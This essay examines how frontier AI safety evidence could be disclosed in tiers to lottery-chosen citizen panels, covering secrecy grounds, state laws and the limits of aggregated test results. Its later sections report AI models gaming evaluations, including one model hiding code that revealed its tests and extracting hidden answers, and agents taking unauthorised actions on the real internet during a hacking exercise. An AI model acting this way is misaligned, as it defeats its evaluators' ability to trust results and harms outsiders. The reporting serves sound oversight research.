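# Tiered disclosure of frontier AI safety evidence to lay panels

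## The panel, its decisions and the evidence it would judge

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and then decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some political theorists and campaigners want ordinary citizens to have a say in that decision through a panel picked by lottery. But the developer holds most of the evidence the panel would need and keeps part of it secret. Tiered disclosure is one response. It splits access to the evidence into levels, so that the panel might see some material in full, some in summary, and some only through a trusted person who has examined it.

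### Choosing a panel by lottery

Sortition is the selection of decision-makers by lot, as for trial juries. Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually write to thousands of randomly chosen addresses, then draw again from the people who accept so that the group roughly matches the population by age, sex, region and education. Members hear and question experts, talk in small groups with facilitators and vote on recommendations. The second draw can only correct for traits the organisers measure, so a panel may still over-represent people who enjoy taking part in meetings.

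The method has a long record outside AI. The OECD had counted almost 600 such assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them. They take time. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met over seven long weekends in 2019 and 2020 and produced 149 proposals.

Choosing the panel by lottery avoids the low turnout of a user vote and doesn't hand the job to an elite, as appointing a board can. Meta has tried both a vote and a board, and Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, thinks both disappointed. Too few users turned out when Facebook put some of its policies to a vote. The Oversight Board that Meta set up later is made up largely of lawyers, former policymakers and civil-society leaders, and has no direct link to the people who use the platform.

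The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* treats sortition and deliberation as the dominant research paradigm and recommends attention to enduring democratic publics instead. That objection has some force for a panel on frontier AI, because a hundred people would know a great deal by their last weekend while the rest of the public knew no more than before. The objection matters less here because the panel has one bounded decision to make.

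### What the panel might decide

The broadest task is to say how much risk is too much. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which set the level of ability at which a model counts as too dangerous without extra safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a more direct alternative, the risk threshold, which states how much risk is acceptable. Their example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

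*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of treating a risk as unacceptable if a system has a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly wants failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can support a number like that with decades of records on parts and flights. An OECD post, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which shares its title with the Koessler paper, reports that participants in discussions around the 2025 AI Action Summit stressed how hard it would be to set similar numbers for frontier AI.

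There is some support for not leaving developers to choose the acceptable level of risk. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts and ran a public consultation alongside, and participants generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set the thresholds together. This falls well short of endorsing lottery panels, but it suggests that few specialists regard the acceptable level of risk as purely technical. Developers also apply their criteria inconsistently, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to make those criteria comparable and interpretable to outsiders as an unsolved problem. A panel that set one level for every developer would remove part of that problem.

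A narrower task is to approve or refuse the release of a particular model. Today executives do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that leaves the final decision to the executive officers or their delegates. The assessors scored that framework at 75% for its protocol on go/no-go decisions and at 0% for a management-level risk committee, since they found no mention of one. A panel would make the decision in place of the executives, or alongside a regulator with the power to make it. If the risk were still too high after the developer had added safeguards, the panel could also order the developer to add more, halt the deployment, or recall a model already on the market.

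A panel could also review an incident afterwards and judge whether the developer or the regulator acted properly. In an August 2026 forum post, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue argues that assemblies should do this kind of review and decide how much risk is acceptable, but should not make the technical diagnosis of an incident.

Each task requires different material. To set a risk level, the panel needs to understand what a one-in-ten-million chance means and what society would give up to achieve it. Most of that material is public. To approve a release, it needs evidence about one unreleased model. To conduct a review, it needs the logs and the messages that people inside the company sent one another at the time.

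### Proposals, and what has actually happened

Proposals for bodies on AI chosen by lottery go back at least to June 2023, when the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, argued for one in Fortune. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the psychologist Gary Marcus had just asked the US Congress for an AI agency modelled on the drug regulator, and the three writers objected that neither man had mentioned the public.

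Landemore has since written two further versions. The first, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), sets out three stages: a fast consultation run through the big chatbots, then an online deliberation among people, then local and national assemblies that feed a global one. The result would be a statement of principles, unenforceable in court, with the kind of authority the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), published a month later, came closer to the question of evidence. Landemore and Tang argue that rival labs and rival governments would slow down together if each could be assured that the others were doing so, which requires verification and a witness all parties find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems,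 which could supply the verification. But evaluators whom the labs engage, and who judge against thresholds the labs wrote, cannot reassure a rival. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that is independent of both labs and governments. The assembly could act as a witness only if it saw some of the evidence, and how much it would see is the difficult part of the idea.

Other designs differ mainly in the lever they use:

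- Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, serving two-year terms after a three-month briefing. It would choose three "constitutions", the documents that specify the values a developer trains into its model, and federal contracts would require a model trained to one of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would analyse the candidates and test how the resulting models perform. The Council would therefore rest on an intermediary's reading of the technical evidence.
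- Antoine Vergne, in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, wants parallel juries, one of them for "Safety Review", with a meta-jury to settle conflicts between them. An open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert brief. Vergne doesn't discuss what happens when a brief contains something that nobody should publish.
- AIRA, short for Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority, is a plan for a global body with an assembly chosen by lot, an executive committee and an arbitration mechanism. Its founders want AI companies to be transparent with the public in all their decisions, which assumes away the problem of secrecy.
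- Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) offers milder options, among them a "deliberative review" in which regional panels and public delegates contribute to scientific reports or summits. The same British organisation is interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build assemblies into international AI governance.

The closest thing to a real lay panel on frontier AI is still the People's Panel on AI of 2023. In the week of the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Connected by Data brought 11 randomly selected members of the public to London. They attended sessions of the AI Fringe, a programme of talks and debates around the summit, and deliberated with the help of facilitators. Their recommendations were advisory and included a global governing body for AI that includes citizens, a UK system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions, and training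 for people whose work AI will change. The members heard experts speak in public, but they saw no developer's safety evidence and were not asked to judge a model.

Larger exercises follow the same format. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, describes the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence as the first national public assembly on AI governance. Expert witnesses were to write short memos, present them and take questions, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. The organisers surveyed members' knowledge of AI before and after but did not test them before letting them vote, and the assembly was to produce a public report. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). About 150 randomly selected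 EU citizens discussed AI among many other topics and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which the Commission says will "inform its work" (The Brussels Times, *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*).

Developers have run consultations too. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew principles for a model from roughly 1,000 Americans in 2023, and Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Both asked participants for their preferences, not for a judgment on whether a model was safe.

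As of late 2026, there is no public sign that any government or developer has given a lottery-chosen panel power over the release of a frontier model. DemocracyNext, which wants selection by lottery to underpin AI governance, says it has no active project on the question. Nobody has yet tested tiered disclosure on the kind of panel it is meant for, so evidence on how it might work has to come mainly from courts, regulators and developers' own publications.

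### What the evidence consists of

Safety evidence is anything put forward to show how risky a model is. Buhl and colleagues organise it around the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer must show otherwise. In their sketch, the supporting file contains a report on how the developer identified risks, the results of consulting experts on where to draw red lines, an evaluation report with methods and test scripts, a report by external red-teamers (people hired to attack the model), and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and the decision-makers receive it.

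Other material accompanies the safety case, some of it much longer. The lengths below are rough, and those without a named document are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Kind of evidence | Who holds it | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | The developer; outside testers for the tests they ran | One percentage, up to dozens of pages of tables |
| Transcripts and logs of tests and real use | The developer | Thousands of exchanges, often more than a person could read |
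| Safety case | The developer, its reviewer and the decision-maker | No settled length, since the practice is new for frontier AI |
| Risk report | The developer, which may publish a version | About 186 pages for Anthropic's report of August 2026 |
| Reports by red-teamers and other outside reviewers | The reviewer and the developer | A few pages to several dozen |
| Incident records | The developer, sometimes also the victim or a regulator | A short notice, up to a full investigation file |

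A risk report is a document in which a developer periodically assesses the risks of its models and defends its decisions about them. At 400 words a page, a 186-page report takes about five hours of steady reading. A panel that sits for several weekends could manage that, though understanding the report would be harder. The running model is also evidence, since a panel member could type in a question and see the response.

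### An invented case, and five tiers

The comparison uses one example throughout, in which the developer, model and numbers are all made up. The developer asks a panel to approve a new model. It reports that it sent the model 2,000 harmful biology prompts, which asked for help making or spreading a dangerous pathogen, and that the safeguards refused 99.4% of them. That is 1,988 refusals, so 12 prompts got through.

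The panel has not heard who wrote the prompts, how refusals were identified, or what the 12 answers contained. The answers might repeat a school textbook, or one might supply the missing step in a recipe. If each exchange ran to 300 words, reading all 2,000 would take about 40 hours, but reading the 12 that matter most would take about 15 minutes. The 12 are therefore short enough to show the panel, but there might be reason to withhold them because sharing an answer that would help an attacker is dangerous.

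A tier is a level of access, defined by what is shown, to whom and under what conditions. Five tiers cover the ways a panel could learn about the test.

| Tier | What the panel receives | Who has seen the full evidence | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated results | Scores, rates and averages | The developer | "99.4% of 2,000 prompts refused" |
| Redacted safety case | The argument and its evidence, with passages removed | The developer | The case for release, with the prompts and the 12 answers blacked out |
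| Attested summary | A short account that the developer signs as accurate | The developer | A signed statement that none of the 12 answers gave real help |
| Trusted intermediary's report | The findings of an independent reviewer | The developer and the reviewer | A biologist's opinion on the 12 answers |
| Direct inspection | The raw material | The developer and panel members | The 12 transcripts, or a session with the model |

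The tiers are only roughly ordered by how much a panel can learn from them. A panel can learn more from a lightly redacted safety case than from a vague report by an intermediary, and a single percentage with a full description of the test behind it may be more useful than either. Tiers can also be combined. A panel could read the redacted case, ask a biologist about the 12 answers, and send two of its members to check that the biologist had described them fairly. The conditions of access matter too. Reading the transcripts in a guarded room, without a phone and under a duty of silence, creates much less risk to the public than receiving them by email, although the panel member reads the same words.

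## Why evidence is withheld and how rules already sort it

The main grounds for keeping safety evidence secret are that disclosure might help people planning harm, weaken the security of the developer's systems, reveal trade secrets, expose private individuals, or spoil test questions the developer wants to reuse. Each can be genuine, but each can also be used to hide an embarrassing result, so each needs a test. A reason that justifies keeping a document off the internet may not justify withholding it from a few dozen people who have promised not to repeat it.

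### Five grounds for secrecy

The most serious reason to withhold evidence is that it could help someone cause mass harm. In the invented case, one of the 12 answers that got past the safeguards might contain the missing step in a recipe for a pathogen. The test is how much that answer adds to what an attacker could already find. Lawmakers in California and Illinois used the same comparison in their definitions of catastrophic risk, which exclude information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The developer can show anyone an answer that repeats a school textbook.

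If the answer does contain the missing step, there is a good case for keeping it from most of the panel as well as from the public. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking it, by accident or on purpose, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then about 63% with 100 readers and about 2% with two. Punishing the leaker wouldn't undo the damage. Most members would also gain little from reading the recipe, because their decision depends on whether it would work, and they would need a biologist to tell them that.

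Evidence can also expose weak points in the developer's systems. A report might give the exact wording that defeats a safeguard, or describe how the company protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The case for withholding these details depends on whether the developer can fix the weakness, and how soon. In ordinary software, specialists often examine a flaw in private before anyone publishes the details, so the secrecy has an end date. If a developer can't offer an end date, it may not know how to fix the flaw, and the panel has a strong interest in knowing that. The panel can learn that the flaw exists, how reliably an attack works and what the attacker gains without reading the attack. Keeping the wording from the public is reasonable, and a panel bound to secrecy will seldom need it.

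Trade secrets are different because a leak mainly costs the company money. Information such as a training method qualifies if a competitor could use it to build or sell something better. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares AI developers with drug companies, which don't publish how they synthesise a drug but do publish trial protocols, adverse event data and statistical analysis plans. By that standard, a developer may withhold how it made a model but not how the model failed in testing. Trade secrecy is a strong reason to withhold evidence from the public but a weak one to withhold it from a panel bound to secrecy, since organisers can exclude anyone who works for a rival and a court can award damages for a leak. Andrea Martinez notes on a law review's website that developers often license information from other firms under confidentiality agreements,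 so the secret may belong to a company that has never agreed to show it to a panel.

Privacy matters most when a panel reviews an incident, because the logs may contain real users' conversations or the name of an employee who raised the alarm. If the log is still useful without the identifying details, as it usually is, the developer has grounds to withhold those details but not the rest of the log. Sometimes the content of a conversation identifies the person, and then a small group under a duty of secrecy could read it in full. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites medical ethics boards as a precedent, since their members review identifiable patient data that is not published.

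Test questions can lose their value once they are public, because they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well by recalling the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe this contamination as widespread and report that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The risk of contamination is a valid ground for withholding questions only while the developer intends to reuse them. It is a very weak ground for withholding them from a panel, because people reading questions on paper in a guarded room don't add them to anyone's training data. Questions that are hazardous in themselves, such as a detailed prompt about a pathogen, fall under the first ground instead.

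A result that would merely delay a launch or worry investors falls under none of the five.

### Who may read what under existing rules

Under California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, a developer may redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must also describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

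New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same grounds and five-year rule (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the 2025 text, so older commentary may describe clauses that no longer exist.

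The redaction clause in Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is almost word for word the same. The governor signed the act on 7 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some duties begin a year later, including the audit duty (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The statutory list of reasons for withholding evidence does not include protecting privacy or preserving the value of test questions. To remove a user's name, a developer would have to rely on another law that protects it. To hide its test questions, it would have to argue that they are trade secrets or that releasing them would endanger public safety. That argument is fairly easy to make for biology prompts but hard to justify for ordinary puzzles.

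The five-year rule makes a later check possible, but the redaction clauses in California and New York give nobody outside the company a right to read the full copy. A state attorney general investigating a false statement, which the same laws forbid, could presumably demand it.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 1 January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, though the developer may insist that the auditor works on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the redaction clause, so the audit should cover whether the redactions were necessary. But the state gets only a redacted copy of the audit report, so a private firm may see more than the regulator does. Because audits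 are annual, a panel asked to approve a new model might also find that no auditor had yet looked at that model's evidence.

All three states exempt some unpublished material from their public-records laws, namely reports of serious incidents and developers' summaries of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes New York's exemption. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months. Officials must restrict access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, according to the text of the Act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. New York developers send their summaries to the state's Department of Financial Services (Davis Polk's *New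 York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*).

| Material | The public | The state regulator | The auditor (Illinois only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency report | Redacted | Redacted, as published | In full |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No access | Receives them, normally every three months | As far as the audit needs them |
| Reports of serious incidents | No access; California and Illinois officials send lawmakers an anonymised yearly report | Receives them | As far as the audit needs them |
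| Audit report | A summary and a redacted copy | A redacted copy | Writes it |

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories give their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, whereas California requires developers to publish theirs. Developers also set their own rules, such as Anthropic's policy on redacting risk reports.

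None of these rules provides for a lay decision-maker. Without a special provision, members of a randomly selected panel would count as members of the public and get the redacted version. The closest the rules come is letting officials share incident reports. California officials may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, and the New York regulator may send them to other governmental entities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A panel set up by a legislature as a public body might qualify to receive these reports. They would help it review an incident, but it would still lack the test transcripts and safety case it needs to approve a release.

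Academic proposals have also left out lay panels. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts information by recipient. Details of training runs and planned uses would go only to government, while information on risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed information of their own. A rival company could therefore learn more about a model's dangers than a citizen asked to approve it. Under the proposal, government recipients should be able to protect sensitive information, understand it, act on it and judge it impartially. A panel chosen by lottery would do well on impartiality and could act if a law gave it the power. Its need for help with technical material and security is a reason to provide expert advisers and secure rooms rather than exclude it.

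### Two ladders that tie secrecy to the strength of a claim

The statutes determine what a developer may withhold, but not how much weight a reader should give a claim that rests on withheld evidence. Two proposals from 2026 address that question for research papers, but developers don't have to follow either one when they release a model.

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a tiered disclosure system to NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. Authors would first list every safety claim in their paper, such as "the model is below our danger threshold". For each claim, they would state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions, and what a reader would need to check the result. The tier would then depend on whether the authors can publish that material without significantly raising the risk of misuse and, if they can't, whether qualified outsiders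 can review it in confidence.

| Tier in the NeurIPS proposal | Who sees the evidence | What the claim may support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone, in enough detail to rerun the test | Any ordinary conclusion |
| Controlled | Independent experts, in confidence; the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody independent | Background only |

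A claim in the restricted tier stays in the paper, but the authors may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that its release is justified. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim.

A fictional model illustrates the tiers. Its makers claim that it falls below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they show those prompts to a committee of experts in confidence. They also claim that refusals on a public test set rose from 71% to 94%, which anyone can check. They report that incidents did not escalate during 90 days of monitoring, but nobody outside can see the records, so that claim counts only as background.

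The committee accepts the claim about the 2,400 prompts with three caveats. The AI system grading the answers disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200, nobody tested the model as an agent using tools on tasks, and nobody checked whether it behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. An 8% error rate across the 2,000 biology prompts would affect about 160 verdicts, far more than the 12 reported failures. The 99.4% refusal rate could therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears, and a panel would learn this only if someone independent had reviewed the grading.

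The restricted tier exists for the most dangerous material, such as working tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Its drawback is that the developers who guard this material most carefully get the least credit for it. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that if a company can't show its evidence even in confidence, that is itself information about the claim. This seems right for a release decision, because letting one cleared specialist read the 12 answers adds little danger, and a developer that refuses even that is asking the panel to take its word. But a panel should probably apply the rule only to claims that a model is safe. If a developer admits that its model is dangerous and can't show why, the panel has good reason to believe it, because the admission goes against the company's interest.

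Navaie's ladder, published in July 2026, has four levels:

- At the public level, researchers release their code, their evaluation methods and aggregate results, along with whatever data the law allows.
- At the next level they publish the same material but redact prompts, weights or details of attacks that would add to someone's capabilities, and they record the reasons.
- Under controlled access, they share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders who try to reproduce the result or break it.
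- Under delayed release, they publish the fact that something exists and the reason for holding it back, then release it once the risk has fallen or safeguards exist.

Delayed release suits a panel poorly because evidence that comes out after the panel votes can't inform its decision. Navaie asks for more evidence as the stakes rise, and claims used to justify deployment must meet all eight principles of his code, including independent verification. But he allows an exception where a committee has documented that the information is hazardous, so a developer might base a release decision on material that no outsider had verified. The NeurIPS rule is stricter on this point and suits a panel better.

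Either rule would greatly change current practice. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten papers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and found no independent verification of the central claim in any of them. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share of papers with such verification could be as high as about 28%.

### Who checks the sorting

All of these schemes rely on someone putting each piece of evidence in the right category, and the developer usually classifies it first. The developer may overstate a document's danger to avoid scrutiny, or understate it and publish something harmful because openness looks good or confidential review is slow.

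The NeurIPS proposal has two checks. Ordinary reviewers look at whether the tier fits the claim, so an author who puts "safe to release" in the restricted tier has to weaken the wording. The expert committee then looks at the controlled material and can decide that it isn't sensitive enough to need protection. Authors who give weak reasons have to revise them. If they refuse a lower tier, the reviewers treat the claim as weaker, and if they claimed confidentiality in bad faith, the conference rejects the paper.

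The committee would be hard to staff because, as Vishwarupe and colleagues admit, the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies under review. They would exclude academics who had taken money from a frontier developer in the past two years and anyone who had written a paper with the submitting authors in the past five. Each review would take five to seven people a total of 40 to 60 hours. That is little compared with the cost of a frontier model, but one conference could manage only about five papers a year at first.

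Navaie focuses on the decision to withhold. A committee must fill in and sign a form stating who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how bad that would be, whether redaction or controlled access would solve the problem, which level of the ladder applies, and when the decision is due for review. A missing answer is a reason to refuse secrecy. The members also sign a public log that shows what kind of material they withheld but not its content. Anyone can challenge the decision. A new committee then reviews it, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first one.

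The weakness is the committee's membership. It must include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had no part in the study, and an outside expert. A company may replace the expert with its own safety team where the knowledge is proprietary, though it must still name one external reviewer for any serious safety claim. The person who wants secrecy therefore sits on the committee, possibly with only one outsider. For a panel, the developer should make its case for secrecy and then leave before the decision.

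Navaie also proposes random audits, in which conferences and funders check whether the materials behind a sample of papers and projects match what the researchers said, so that anyone who fabricates materials risks being caught. A panel could audit redactions the same way, since checking every one may take too long. Suppose a safety case has 40 redactions, four of them unjustified. An independent checker who draws ten at random and reads the hidden text has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. The draw needs no expertise, so the panel could make it in public and ask the checker to report whether each passage falls under a genuine ground for secrecy and whether it could change the decision (its materiality). An unjustified redaction would cast doubt on the developer's others, and the panel could ask for a check of all 40.

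## Aggregated evaluation results

An aggregated result, such as "99.4% of 2,000 prompts refused", is the easiest safety evidence to give a panel, because it takes seconds to read and can't help anyone make a pathogen. It also shows how often the model failed to refuse. A member who read only the 12 answers that got through would know how harmful they were, but not how common such answers were. But testers make many decisions in producing such a number, and different reasonable decisions can lead to very different numbers.

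### From test runs to one number

In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union warn that automatic grading can push testers to choose tasks that a machine can score easily. The guide covers tests of ability and leaves out refusal tests like the invented one, but refusal tests have the same problem. Counting refusals is much easier than measuring whether an answer would help a beginner in a laboratory, so a developer may report the refusal rate and leave the panel to assume the rest.

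Testers then decide how hard to push the model, a process called elicitation. They can reword prompts, allow more attempts, let the model reason for longer or switch off its safeguards. Tests of dangerous abilities tend to look more reassuring when testers do less of this. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives models up to 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text) per run on its easier hacking challenges and up to 50 million on the harder ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges. Someone who saw only that figure wouldn't know about the token limit, or that AISI had averaged five runs.

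*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it released its o1 model. The company called its danger tests a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting or longer runs could reveal more ability. Scores may instead be too high if testers refine their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score.

The reported failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt on one attempt in ten. A tester who averages many attempts will record a failure rate of 10%. A tester who sends the prompt ten times and goes by the majority will almost always record a refusal. A tester who counts the prompt as failed if any of the ten attempts succeeds will record a failure about 65% of the time. The third method comes closest to an attacker who keeps trying. The International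 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

Finally, someone compares the number with a threshold and turns it into a label. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" risk overall because it used the highest category score as the overall rating, and persuasion had scored medium. Samadi argues that readers may remember such a label and forget the method behind it. Labels can also hide uncertainty. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it released the model with stronger protections. A panel told only that a model was "not shown to cross the threshold" couldn't distinguish that case from a clear pass.

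### One evaluation with three results

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this is different from how long the model runs. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

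Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
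|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The confidence interval is a range of values reasonably consistent with the data. The upper end of the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

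Counting cheating as failure means assuming that Sol couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be too harsh. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it never did. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The first estimate is probably too low and the last too high, but the gap between them is very wide. The choice also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

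METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A panel given only the "11.3 hours" figure might have thought the measurement justified the conclusion.

The panel would also not have learned about the cheating. METR detected it at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. None of the three estimates conveys that rate, which could matter more than the time horizon to a panel worried that a model might evade human control. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would also have counted as success in all three estimates.

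### Two readings of a biology trial

People who test AI models for biological risk often want to know the "uplift", which is how much a model raises a person's chance of success. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured it in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

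The researchers had decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from chatbots cutting success by three quarters to more than doubling it. The result therefore does not show that chatbots failed to help novices. If one more person with a chatbot had finished and one fewer without, the chatbot group would have been ahead by 6.5% to 5.3%.

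The trial had too few successes to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore ran a second analysis, which they had not planned, that pooled the results from all five tasks. In this analysis, a chatbot made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35). The pooled analysis uses far more of the data, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But researchers who choose an analysis after seeing disappointing results have more freedom to find an effect, and both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect.

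The results also depended on who was counted. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance. These rates count people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 64 people in each group who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. Counting everyone is the safer way to compare the groups, since the chatbots might affect who gives up, but a panel worried about determined attackers might reasonably care more about the people who kept going.

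Hong and colleagues also changed the definition of success for producing a virus. After the trial ended, they lowered the required amount to a fifth of the original because they could give participants only limited material. They did this before they knew who had used a chatbot, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour either group. A panel should still hear about a change like this, because it would be a serious warning sign if the researchers had known who was in each group.

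The trial appears to give some evidence against a very large uplift for novices on these tasks, but not enough to distinguish a modest uplift from none. It provides much less evidence about newer models. The models in the trial also changed partway through, with GPT-5 becoming available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier AI.

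### One bad run in a good average

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but in 10 of the runs they also took unauthorised actions on the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. A developer could accurately summarise this as "92% of runs stayed within bounds", or as an average of 0.16 unauthorised actions per run.

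Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, which occurred in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no unauthorised actions in 44 runs combined, but an average of about nine runs per model is too few to rule out such actions by any of them.

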